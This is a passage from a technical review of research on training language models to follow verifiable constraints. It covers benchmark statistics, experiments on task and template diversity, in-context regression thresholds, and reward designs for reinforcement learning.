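For a pass rate of 0.45 on IFBench's 300 prompts, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/300) = 0.029, or 2.9 points. If two models have the same standard error and their scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 4.1 points. At the usual 95 percent threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the scores must differ by about 8 points to be significantly different. The 1.3-point gap that Pyatkin and colleagues found between GRPO and DPO on IFBench is far smaller.

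Two models that take the same test do not have independent scores, because both tend to pass the easy prompts and fail the hard ones. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this pattern when they sampled responses from five models. A paired comparison uses it by looking at the difference on each prompt:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 4.1 to 2.9 points and the threshold from 8 to about 5.6. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually close to a single model's error, as it is in this example.

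Suppose the narrow model passes 135 prompts and the broad one passes 153, a difference of 6 points. Both pass 105 of them, so the narrow model alone passes 30 and the broad model alone passes 48. The 222 prompts on which they agree don't help show which is better. In a paired calculation, the standard error is 2.9 points and the difference is just over the significance threshold, while in an unpaired one it is well below. Researchers can do the paired calculation only if they have the result for every prompt, which is a good reason to publish those results along with the overall scores.

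Sampling several responses to each prompt and averaging the results reduces the error further. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, states that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing alone lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and that pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. His data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the improvement may differ for tests of constraint following.

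Clustering, by contrast, makes the basic formula underestimate the standard error. IFBench has about five prompts per template, and a model that cannot write with words of prime length will probably fail all the prompts that require it. Those five failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, but the basic formula treats them as independent. On three tests with related questions, Miller found corrected standard errors between 1.1 and 3 times the uncorrected ones.

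For clusters of equal size g, with a correlation ρ between results in the same cluster, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (g − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.3 on IFBench, the standard error rises from 2.9 to about 4.3 points, and the difference between two independent scores must be about 12 points to be significant. If a model either passed or failed every prompt with a given template, the test would amount to 58 observations and the threshold would be about 18 points. A paired comparison needs the same correction, applied to the differences, because a newly learned skill may help on every prompt with a given template.

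Any claim about unseen constraints in general needs this correction, because the templates are then a sample of all possible constraints. With ρ at 0.3, even unlimited prompts for the same 58 templates would reduce the standard error only from 4.3 to 3.6 points. Writing more templates would reduce it much further.

These calculations don't account for the randomness of training. Two runs with the same data can produce different models, and runs with two different random sets of five templates probably differ more. More test prompts cannot remove this variation, so researchers have to repeat the training. Five runs at each of four values of K would make 20 in total. Each would use a new random set of templates, except at K = 54, where only the random seed can change. Pyatkin and colleagues' runs took about a day for 2,000 steps on eight GPUs. At that speed, 20 runs would take about three weeks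 on one eight-GPU machine.

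## Fixed-size experiments with rewriting rules and ordinary language tasks

Zhang, Wang and Charton ran the fixed-size experiment with rules for rewriting strings of letters, which a script can generate in any quantity. They released three versions of the study in 2024: *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* in February, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* in May and *Only-IF* in October. With the total amount of training data held fixed, their model could apply new rules when the data contained about a thousand rules, but not when it contained only a few, however many examples of each rule it had seen.

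### Rewriting strings of letters

Each example consists of a rule x → y and a string. The model has to replace the first occurrence of x in the string with y. With the rule iss → art, "mississippi" becomes "martissippi". In most of the experiments, the strings had 50 letters and the patterns had 20. Although each rule is simple, an ordered list of such rules can express any computer program.

The model was a small GPT-2 with six layers, roughly five million parameters and no pretraining. Every training set held one million examples, so a set with 100 rules had 10,000 strings per rule, and a set with 100,000 rules had 10. After 50 passes through the data, the model was tested on 100,000 examples whose rules did not appear in training.

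Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. Success rose steeply in between, but Zhang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for where. The first two versions of their paper put the transition at around 400 rules but elsewhere treat 500 as the minimum. The last version gives the lower limit as 300 in one passage and 500 in another. These figures may describe different points on the same curve, so the evidence only places the transition at roughly a few hundred rules.

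Models handled new rules even when the training set had so many rules that each appeared only a handful of times. Zhang and colleagues did not see the eventual fall in accuracy that the research on dividing a fixed budget between tasks would suggest.

### Inapplicable, rare and narrow rules

In a second experiment, between 10 and 50 percent of the training strings did not contain the rule's pattern, and the model had to return them unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged, which would score 50 percent on a test split evenly between strings with and without the pattern. Zhang and colleagues scored the two cases separately, which exposed the failure. Models trained on more than about 400 rules handled both cases, and the share of strings without the pattern made little difference. Tests of real constraints can hide the same problem, since a model that ignores "use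 at most 300 words" will often pass by accident.

In the next experiment, some rules were much more common than others, as in most real datasets. Models trained on 10,000 or 100,000 rules still performed well, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the shares became uneven enough. Zhang and colleagues argue that a rule with less than 0.1 percent of the data contributes little, which left the model with fewer than 500 useful rules. But rarity alone cannot explain the drop, because models trained on an even set of 10,000 rules did well with only 0.01 percent of the data for each rule.

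More likely, the common rules crowded out the rest. A standard way to measure this is the effective number of rules, where pᵢ is the share of the data that uses rule i:

effective number = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

If 1,000 rules are equally common, the effective number of rules is 1,000. If 10 of them make up 90 percent of the data, the effective number falls to about 12. Counting templates can similarly overstate the breadth of a constraint dataset.

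In the most important variant, Zhang and colleagues restricted the patterns to three families: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) and mirrored sequences (abccbaabc). A number k sets how many times the letters or sequences repeat, and a higher k makes the rules more restricted. The researchers trained models on highly restricted rules and tested them on less restricted ones.

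A model trained on one family could apply new rules of the same kind, but Zhang and colleagues report that its accuracy on looser rules was always zero. Combining the repeated-letter and repeated-sequence families did not help. When all three families were combined, models trained on 500 rules still failed, but models trained on 5,000 reached high accuracy, even on unrestricted rules. The models therefore needed both many rules and different kinds of rules.

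It is less clear that three families were needed. Zhang and colleagues report only one of the three possible pairs, the one without the mirrored family. Mirrored rules failed when used alone, but they might have worked when combined with just one other family.

Variety in the strings mattered too. The researchers changed how many times the pattern occurred in each training string, then tested on strings with 1 to 20 occurrences. With 500 rules, models that always saw the same number of occurrences scored between 0 and 7 percent, while a model that saw five different numbers scored 62 percent. With 1,000 rules, the models that saw one number scored 28 to 71 percent, and the model that saw five scored 94 percent. More varied strings reduced the number of rules a model needed, but with only 200 rules every model scored zero. In constraint training, the strings correspond to users' requests,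 which is a reason to vary those as well.

### Ciphers and algebra with pretrained models

Most pretrained language models can already replace one string with another, so Zhang and colleagues had the model replace a word in a sentence and also encrypt the new word by shifting each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. If the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by one, "The cat slept" becomes "The eph slept". The training sets contained 40,000 examples. In 40 percent of them, the word to be replaced was absent and the sentence had to stay the same.

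Llama 2 7B behaved much like the small model. After training on few rules, it handled only the sentences that needed no change, and with more rules it learned the full task. At 9,000 rules, removing half of the data evenly across the rules did not hurt performance, but removing it unevenly did.

In the algebra experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 50,000 examples, each with an abstract rule and an expression to apply it to. For example, given the rule a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and the expression (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², the model has to recognise that a is 2x + 5 and b is 3y − 6, then write (2x + 5 + 3y − 6)(2x + 5 − (3y − 6)). They found that accuracy on unseen rules improved as the number of abstract rules rose and the total number of examples stayed fixed, although the model saw fewer examples of each rule.

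They also tested a model meant to specialise in certain rules by having it apply those rules to expressions more deeply nested than those in training. With the size of the training set fixed, replacing some examples of these rules with examples of other rules improved accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy fell because the model had too little practice on the rules it was meant to learn. The other rules helped more when they were more varied.

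### Code and general instructions

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real datasets, beginning with programming. They trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on 20,000 coding examples, and it averaged 64.2 percent on four programming tests. When they replaced 2,000 of the examples with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the average rose to 67.1 percent, but when they replaced 5,000, it was only 64.5 percent. For CodeQwen 7B, replacing 2,000 examples raised the average from 65.4 to 68.1 percent, and it reached 68.5 percent when half of the replacements came from a dataset of reasoning problems instead.

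These gains are small. DeepSeek-Coder's improvement on HumanEval, from 62.2 to 68.3 percent, amounts to ten problems out of 164, and its score on the basic version of MBPP, another of the tests, fell from 75.7 to 75.4 percent. With 4,000 Alpaca examples, the two models have identical scores on all four tests, which looks like a copying error, so the true shape of the decline is uncertain for at least one of them.

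Zhang and colleagues stress that their best 20,000-example mixture for DeepSeek-Coder beat a model trained on 75,000 coding examples, which averaged 66.4 percent. However, the larger runs updated all of the model's weights, while the smaller ones trained only a small set of added weights. A fairer comparison is between mixtures of 75,000 examples, where replacing 2,500 coding examples with equal amounts of general instructions and reasoning problems raised the average to 68.4 percent.

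The experiment on general instructions is closer to constraint following because its tests included IFEval. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, coding and logic problems, either alone or with part of it replaced by one of two general datasets, Alpaca or OpenOrca.

| Training data | Total examples | IFEval score | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract only | 20,000 | 25.3 | 39.1 |
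| Half UltraInteract, half Alpaca | 20,000 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
| Half UltraInteract, half OpenOrca | 20,000 | 43.9 | 44.9 |
| UltraInteract only | 40,000 | 24.0 | 41.0 |
| UltraInteract only | 80,000 | 24.7 | 41.7 |

Quadrupling the amount of UltraInteract data did not improve the IFEval score, while replacing half of the smallest set with OpenOrca raised it by more than 18 points. This is strong evidence that more data of the same kind can fail to improve constraint following, but weaker evidence that variety itself helps, because nobody counted the types of instruction in each dataset. Most IFEval tasks require ordinary prose, which a model is unlikely to practise on maths and coding problems. Alpaca and OpenOrca are both general datasets, but their scores differed by more than seven points at the same size, so something besides breadth also affected the result.

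Work on choosing data shows a smaller effect. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selected a tenth of a general dataset by estimating how much each example would help with related ones, and skipped candidates too similar to those already chosen. A judging model compared a model trained on this tenth with one trained on the full dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained on the tenth won by a net 21.5 percent of prompts, or 15.5 percent without the similarity rule. On a second dataset, it won by 16.9 percent with the rule and 15.4 percent without it.

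### Scaling the number of tasks

In *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 language tasks, far more than the number of templates in any constraint dataset. Each task, such as classifying texts or rewriting questions, came with written instructions. They trained models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 others from categories left out of training. They scored the models' answers by how closely they overlapped with reference answers.

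One study varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. With a T5 model of three billion parameters, each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by a roughly constant amount, up to 757 tasks. Adding examples per task stopped helping at 64. Training on more tasks could make up for a smaller model. T5-large, about a quarter as big, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the larger model scored 48.4 after training on 128.

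Each new task also added data, so this experiment did not hold dataset size fixed. But Wang and colleagues found no benefit from using more than 64 examples per task, so the extra data probably helped only because it came from new tasks. This assumes that the limit of 64 also holds for smaller sets of tasks.

*RLVE* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning. Its developers trained each of four language models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping the rest of the setup the same. Each environment supplies problems whose answers a program can check. On 50 environments left out of training, all four models did better as the number of training environments rose, with gains already present by 16. The developers used only one set of each size, and each larger set contained the smaller ones, so some of the gain may have come from the particular environments added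 rather than their number.

### Why too few tasks lead to memorisation

Zhang and colleagues give no theoretical explanation for their threshold. The most likely explanation comes from experiments on in-context regression, in which a model sees pairs of inputs and outputs, infers the rule connecting them and predicts the next output. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers from scratch on this problem. Each task was a hidden set of eight weights, and the model saw up to 16 noisy pairs. The researchers varied the number of tasks but kept the total at 128 million training sequences.

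A model can solve the problem in two ways. It can memorise the training tasks and pick whichever fits the pairs best, or it can calculate the weights from the pairs. With a single weight w and noise variance σ², the two estimates are:

memorising: ŵ = c₁w₁ + … + c_Kw_K, with cᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢx)²/2σ²)

calculating: ŵ = Σxy/(Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the training tasks were "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the new task is "multiply by 10". The model is given the pairs (1, 10) and (2, 20), and σ² is 0.25. The memorising method picks 3, the nearest training weight, and predicts 9 for an input of 3. The calculating method estimates the weight as 50/5.25, or about 9.5, and predicts 28.6 for the same input, close to the correct 30.

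Memorising gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, and transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks did almost exactly that. With more tasks, they moved towards calculating. Even in this simple setting, whether more sequences per task helped depended on the number of tasks. Just below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, adding sequences pushed the model towards memorising and made it worse on new tasks, while above the threshold it made the model better on them.

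*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between error and complexity. Memorising fits the training data better but becomes more complex with every added task, while the calculating method does not. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found two separate limits on memorising. Adding tasks slows it down but barely affects how fast the general method develops, and a model eventually has no room to store more tasks.

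Researchers disagree about whether longer training moves the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that training a small model for four times as long did not move it. Wurgaft and colleagues found that with a moderate number of tasks, a model may first learn the general method and then switch to memorising as training continues, and that the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. If models do switch this way, the apparent threshold depends partly on when the researchers stop training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

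*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) supports the basic result with a fixed-size experiment. It kept the total at 1.2 million prompts and raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192, which cut the prompts per task from 50,000 to 6,250. The gap in performance between training tasks and new tasks narrowed for both kinds of learner in the study, although one became less accurate on its training tasks.

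Regression also provides a parallel to the narrow rewriting rules. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each task as a direction and drew the training tasks from within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. An angle of 180 degrees allowed every direction. Models trained with angles below about 120 degrees handled new tasks within the range but failed outside it. Models trained with larger angles handled every direction, including ones absent from training.

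Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models with different angles and between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks failed on all new tasks, while those trained on many tasks from a narrow range succeeded only within that range. To succeed everywhere, models needed both enough tasks and a wide enough range. Changing the number of layers did not change the 120-degree threshold.

### How far the threshold applies to constraints

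Zhang and colleagues' 1,000 rewriting rules all share one constraint template, "replace x with y", with different values in the blanks. Their threshold is therefore the number of values a model needed to handle new values, which is the smallest kind of novelty. A developer can easily meet that requirement for real constraints by filling the blanks with a script. The algebra rules, the tasks in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* and the environments in *RLVE* are closer to separate templates. Results from all three also support breadth, but the last two show steady improvement, with no sign of a required minimum in the hundreds.

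A pretrained model also has less to learn than the small GPT-2, which had to learn what a rule was and scored zero on new rules until it did. A modern language model can already interpret "do not use commas", and may fail only because it loses track of the constraint while writing. Even when the examples of IFEval's templates were left out of its training data, Tülu 3 passed some IFEval-OOD prompts. Training on constraints probably strengthens an existing ability, which could take far fewer than 300 templates.

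This threshold comes from one small model and one task, and nobody has measured an equivalent for constraint templates. If it applied directly to templates, training on both IFEval and IFTrain could never help with a new constraint, because together they have only 54 templates. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a small transformer and about eight times as high for a larger one. It roughly doubled when the number of weights in each task doubled, and it fell when the researchers penalised large parameters more heavily during training.

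Pretrained models can still learn to ignore instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) examined supervised fine-tuning on two games, a box-pushing puzzle and a card game in which the prompt states what the face cards are worth. When the instructions were the same in every training example, the models learned to ignore them and kept playing by the old rules after the instructions changed. Varying the instructions during training greatly improved performance on new variants. A model trained on a constraint dataset that always used "at most 100 words" could similarly learn to write short answers regardless of the number in the prompt.

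The result on narrow rules is the most likely to carry over, because it does not depend on a particular count and Goddard and colleagues found the same pattern in a different task. Most of the templates in IFEval and IFTrain concern countable features of the text, and adding fifty more like them might not make a model any better at arranging the steps of an argument in a given order.

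## Adding constraint templates, values and combinations in reinforcement learning

Pyatkin and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on the breadth of training data with real constraints. They trained models with GRPO and varied one property of the training prompts at a time: the number of templates, the number of examples per template, the values used to fill in the templates, or the number of constraints per prompt. Over the range they tried, adding templates had little effect on IFBench scores, while combining constraints had a larger effect.

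Most runs start from Tülu 3 8B after DPO, and some start from Qwen2.5-7B. With templates from both IFTrain and IFEval, the full recipe raised Tülu's score from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 percent on IFBench. The 19-point gain on IFBench is good evidence that training on some constraints helps with others, though a much smaller pool of constraints might have produced most of that gain.

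### The number of templates

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the number of constraint templates by keeping all 29 from IFTrain and adding 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 from IFEval. The IFEval score was highest with all 25. They describe performance on IFBench as "less affected" by the number of added templates, yet conclude that "a larger set and larger variety of constraints is beneficial for generalization".

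That conclusion doesn't follow from this experiment. Training on 5 IFEval templates leaves out the other 20 in the IFEval test, while training on 25 covers them all. Practice on the tested templates would therefore raise the IFEval score even without transfer. IFBench is the better measure of transfer, and its scores changed little.

The experiment is also weak evidence against a benefit from breadth, because the number of templates, K, ranges only from 34 to 54. In *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by a roughly constant amount. Going from 34 to 54 templates is only two thirds of a doubling, while going from 5 to 54 would be nearly three and a half. If templates follow the same pattern and each doubling adds 3 points, going from 34 to 54 would raise the IFBench score by 2 points, too little to detect with 300 prompts.

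Tülu 3's earlier training had already included the added templates, so the broader runs mostly repeated constraints from that training. Adding IFTrain's templates to IFEval's would have been a better test, because IFTrain's were new to the model.

Pyatkin and colleagues do not state the size of each breadth run. If every run had 60,000 prompts with one constraint each, the examples per template would fall from about 1,765 to 1,111 as the number of templates, K, rises from 34 to 54. Having fewer examples per template could then offset the benefit of the new templates and leave the IFBench score flat. If they instead kept the number of examples per template constant, the broadest run had 20 more templates and 59 percent more data but still gained little. That would be stronger evidence that 34 templates were already enough for this model.

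The scores by category suggest that the choice of templates matters. The table shows these scores for Tülu before and after the full recipe, and for a model trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| IFBench category | Tülu before | Tülu after | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% | 67.7% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% | 71.1% |

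Tülu's largest gain, 41 points, was on word constraints. Five of the 13 templates in that category resemble IFTrain templates. They concern palindromes, paragraphs that start and end with the same word, a keyword at a set position, limits on repeating words, and the first letters of neighbouring words. If the prompts are spread evenly, going from zero to a perfect score on those five would add 38 points, so similar training templates could explain most of Tülu's gain. They cannot explain all of Qwen's score, because even if Qwen passed every prompt for those five, it must also have passed nearly half of the prompts for the other eight.

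### Examples per template

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained on between 10 and 1,000 examples of each constraint. With one constraint per prompt and all 54 templates, this comes to between 540 and 54,000 prompts. They draw no conclusion about how many examples a template needs.

Repeating an example in supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the same answer again, whereas in GRPO the model writes new responses each time a prompt is repeated, and the verifier scores them. In most of their runs, Yoon and colleagues made four passes over the 95,373 prompts of the public training set, with eight responses per prompt in each pass, for a total of about three million scored responses. A run with a tenth of the prompts and ten times as many passes would produce the same number.

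Using fewer prompts would still reduce the variety of requests and values, so an experiment on examples per template partly measures the effect of that variety unless the researchers hold it fixed. The rewriting experiments gave a reason to expect this variety to have an effect, because the model needed fewer rules when the strings were more varied.

In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on the number of examples. They are a different group from the one that studied rewriting rules, but they used the same public training data, keeping only the 45,374 prompts with three to five constraints. They found that reinforcement learning reliably improved easy templates, while some templates that the model rarely satisfied at the start hardly improved.

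Their remedy begins with a short warm-up before reinforcement learning. They measure the model's accuracy on each template, pick those below a threshold, and sample responses to find ones that satisfy the chosen constraint. If none do, they add a sentence telling the model to focus on that constraint first. From the responses that satisfy it, they keep the one that meets the most other constraints in the prompt. They then fine-tune the model on the kept responses for one pass.

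An ablation varied which templates the warm-up included and the maximum number of examples per template. A threshold of 50 percent accuracy worked better than 10 percent, which kept only the hardest templates, or 100 percent, which included easy ones too. A maximum of 100 examples per template generally worked better than 500. At the best setting, the warm-up used only 900 examples.

This is one of the few experiments on real constraints that vary K and m separately. More templates helped up to a point, and five times as many examples generally made the result worse. But changing either one also changed the total number of examples, and the templates added by raising the threshold were easier. All the runs were followed by reinforcement learning on the full pool, so the result applies to preparing a model for that training and does not establish that 100 examples would be enough for the training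 itself.

### The values in the blanks

A template such as "at most N sentences" can be broad or narrow depending on the values of N. Pyatkin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the training values. In the first, they came from the same range as the test values. In the second, the training range included the test values and extended beyond them. In the third, the two ranges did not overlap, so the model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20.

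In IFEval tests at several points in training, the model trained on a range of values separate from the test's was consistently the worst. The model trained on the wider range did about as well as the one trained on the test's own range, and often better. If the datasets were the same size, the wider range gave the model fewer examples with values like those in the test, so this result suggests that variety made up for having fewer such examples.

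The poor result for separate ranges is harder to interpret. A model that usually writes 12 sentences already satisfies any limit between 20 and 40, so all 16 responses pass that constraint and GRPO gets no signal from it. A limit of 5 sentences would require the model to change its answer. The model trained on the high limits may have failed the low ones because it was never trained to shorten a response, rather than because it had learned something specific to the numbers 20 to 40.

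A cleaner version would train and test on limits of equal difficulty. For instance, one could train the model on even limits between 4 and 20 sentences and test it on odd ones, after checking that the starting model passes both equally often.

Pyatkin and colleagues report this comparison only for IFEval. More varied values may help a model with templates it was trained on but not with new ones. Adding them takes little effort because a script can fill in the blanks, and Pyatkin and colleagues' full recipe already uses widened ranges for IFEval's templates.

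### Several constraints per prompt

In the fourth experiment, each training prompt had at least one constraint and at most n, with n between 1 and 6. For Tülu, the researchers found that allowing five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. A published summary of the paper by Pyatkin and colleagues lists these scores for Qwen2.5, and its figures for five constraints match those the paper gives for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B:

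| Maximum constraints per training prompt | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 79.9% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 55.8% |
| 6 | 85.8% | 54.1% |

Every run with combinations beat the run without them on both tests. Scores peaked with a maximum of three combined constraints on IFBench and six on IFEval. The 10.6-point rise on IFBench from one constraint to three exceeds the 8 points needed to separate two independent scores, but not the 12 needed if prompts that share a template tend to pass or fail together. The 5.4-point fall beyond three could easily be noise. So the evidence favours using more than one constraint, but is too weak to show that three is best.

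Combining constraints adds variety without requiring new templates. From 54 templates, a developer can form 1,431 pairs and 24,804 sets of three, minus those that conflict. A model trained on many of these combinations may learn to track whatever constraints a prompt contains, whereas a model trained on one constraint at a time could learn to handle each one separately.

At least two less interesting explanations are possible. One is that the model gets more practice with constraints. If each number of constraints from one to six is equally common, a prompt has 3.5 on average, so 60,000 prompts contain 210,000 constraints, compared with 60,000 if each prompt has only one. To control for this, a researcher could give the single-constraint run 3.5 times as many prompts, or compare the runs after equal numbers of constraints.

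The other is that GRPO wastes fewer prompts. Suppose a model passes each constraint 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. With one constraint, all 16 responses pass on about 19 percent of prompts, and the model learns nothing from those prompts. With three constraints, all 16 responses pass all three on less than 1 percent of prompts. Harder single constraints would also reduce the waste, so a run with one difficult constraint per prompt would help show whether combining constraints has a separate benefit.

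### Other changes with the same templates

Several other choices moved the IFBench score without adding any templates.

| Change | Model | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO instead of DPO | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 29.3% | 30.6% |
| Starting from the base model, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 54.1% |
| Adding multi-turn prompts to one-turn ones | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.9% | 54.8% |
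| Warm-up and a reward for rare successes | Qwen3-1.7B | 35.1% | 44.3% |
| Warm-up and a reward for rare successes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 48.4% |

The small difference between GRPO and DPO is probably partly due to the choice of prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues trained both methods on the 31,751 prompts that had yielded preference pairs, which were disproportionately easy. Only 2 percent of the fully successful responses were to prompts with five constraints, so this selection removed many of the hard prompts that GRPO can learn from but DPO cannot.

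Comparing their GRPO runs supports this. Starting from the same Tülu model, GRPO reached 30.6 percent on IFBench with those prompts and 44.6 percent with the full recipe. Both runs drew on the same template pools, so the 14-point gap must come from something else, such as the number of prompts, their difficulty or the length of training. The gap on IFEval was under 3 points.

The lower score in the second row of the table belongs to Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. Pyatkin and colleagues found the same pattern in two other families. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7 percent and the instruction-tuned version scored 45.9 percent. For OLMo 2, the base version scored 46.6 percent and the instruction-tuned version scored 44.6 percent. On IFEval, the instruction-tuned versions did slightly better in all three families.

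Earlier training on IFEval's templates may have made the tuned models rigid. However, the base models also used a prompt format that made them reason before answering, and they could write up to 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the result to the reasoning. *COMPLEXIF* supports this explanation, because turning on reasoning alone raised one model's score there by 15 points. Training the tuned models with the same format and token limit would show whether the earlier training was responsible.

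Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on multi-turn prompts lowered its one-turn score to 34.7 percent, while training on a mix of one-turn and multi-turn prompts raised it to 54.8 percent. The constraint templates were the same, but the mix presented them in more varied settings.

The last two rows come from Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who combined their warm-up with a new reward. Under the usual reward, avoiding commas earns as much as including a palindrome, so a model can collect most of its reward from the easy constraints. They instead make each success worth more when it is rare. If n of the K responses in a group satisfy a constraint (here K is the group size, not the number of templates), satisfying it is worth:

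1 − n/K

Suppose 12 of 16 responses avoid commas and 2 include a palindrome. Avoiding commas is then worth 0.25 and including the palindrome 0.875. The reward averages these values over all the constraints in the prompt, with zero for any that the response fails. It also adds a bonus for meeting pairs of constraints that responses seldom meet together:

1 − (responses meeting both)/(responses meeting the rarer one)

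If only one response meets both constraints, the pair is worth 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, which the researchers double to 1. That response earns 0.56 + 1 = 1.56. A response that only avoids commas earns 0.125, and one that only includes the palindrome earns 0.44. Under the usual reward, the three responses would earn 2, 1 and 1, respectively.

Ordinary GRPO alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's strict IFBench score from 18.5 to 35.1 percent. The warm-up added 4.1 points and the new reward another 5.1. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they added 3.6 and 5.3 points. All of these runs used the same prompts for reinforcement learning, so the extra gain of about 9 points came from better use of the existing templates.

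The full pool also has fewer than 54 useful templates, because Zhang, Yin and colleagues' models never passed one group of training constraints, which includes copying the text between two character positions. Before writing new templates, a developer could make these ones learnable, perhaps by shortening the passages to copy.

### Generating constraints automatically

Writing templates by hand is slow, so some researchers have language models produce them. Their expectation that more templates will help is partly an extrapolation. *VerIF* trained on five categories (length, keywords, format, content and style) and improved on most of IFEval's categories, including some that its training data did not cover. The improvements were larger in the covered categories, so *VerIF* infers that richer data would help further, but it did not test this by training on a richer set.

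*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to checking it. The paper describes every constraint by its scope (the piece of the response it governs), its target (what to measure there) and its range (the allowed values). In "the last sentence of each paragraph must contain exactly two commas", the scope is the last sentence of each paragraph, the target is the number of commas, and the range is exactly two.

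The scheme has four kinds of scope, six kinds of target and six kinds of range. That allows up to 144 combinations, not counting nested scopes, although some make no sense. For each sensible combination, a language model wrote constraints in ten rounds of five, and was shown its earlier ones so that it would not repeat them. The model then merged constraints into longer prompts. The training set, ScopeInstruct, has 16,968 prompts with an average of about five constraints each.

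A judging model checks each response against constraints generated this way, which have no handwritten checking functions. If it needs a small program to measure the target, it writes one, runs it, and uses the output. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method agreed with human labels on 93.5 percent of constraints, compared with 86.0 percent for a rule-based verifier.

Wen and colleagues also replaced the pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. A title that must have exactly eight words but has ten misses the required length by 2/8 = 0.25, so it gets a grade of exp(−3 × 0.25) = 0.47. The reward for the whole response is the number of constraints met plus the average grade of those failed, divided by the total number of constraints. A response that meets three out of four constraints and fails only on this title scores 3.47/4 = 0.87. Because the grades are averaged, all the failed constraints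 together add less than one met constraint, so a model cannot gain by nearly meeting several constraints instead of fully meeting one.

They compared their data with that of *VerIF* and two other training frameworks, HIR and MulDimIF. The table includes Self-BLEU, which measures how much the constraints overlap in wording, so a lower value means more variety. The last two columns give strict IFBench scores for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which scored 29.7 and 31.0 percent before training.

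| Training data and reward | Prompts | Self-BLEU | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulDimIF | 8,000 | 0.961 | 39.3% | 34.7% |
| HIR | 16,000 | 0.931 | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| VerIF | 22,000 | 0.918 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| ScopeInstruct, all constraints must pass | 17,000 | 0.834 | 47.7% | 45.7% |
| ScopeInstruct, fraction that pass | 17,000 | 0.834 | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| ScopeInstruct, graded | 17,000 | 0.834 | 49.7% | 53.7% |

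For both models, the more varied the dataset, the higher the IFBench score, across all four datasets. ScopeInstruct gave the highest score even with the plainest reward and fewer prompts than *VerIF*. The pattern does not hold on IFEval, where HIR beat ScopeInstruct unless ScopeInstruct had the graded reward. This difference is consistent with variety helping mainly with unfamiliar constraints.

The comparison between HIR and ScopeInstruct is the closest to a fixed-size experiment. The two sets are nearly the same size, and their requests overlap because Wen and colleagues took ScopeInstruct's starting requests from HIR and MulDimIF. With the simplest reward, ScopeInstruct scored 6.0 points higher than HIR for the smaller model and 6.4 points higher for the larger one.

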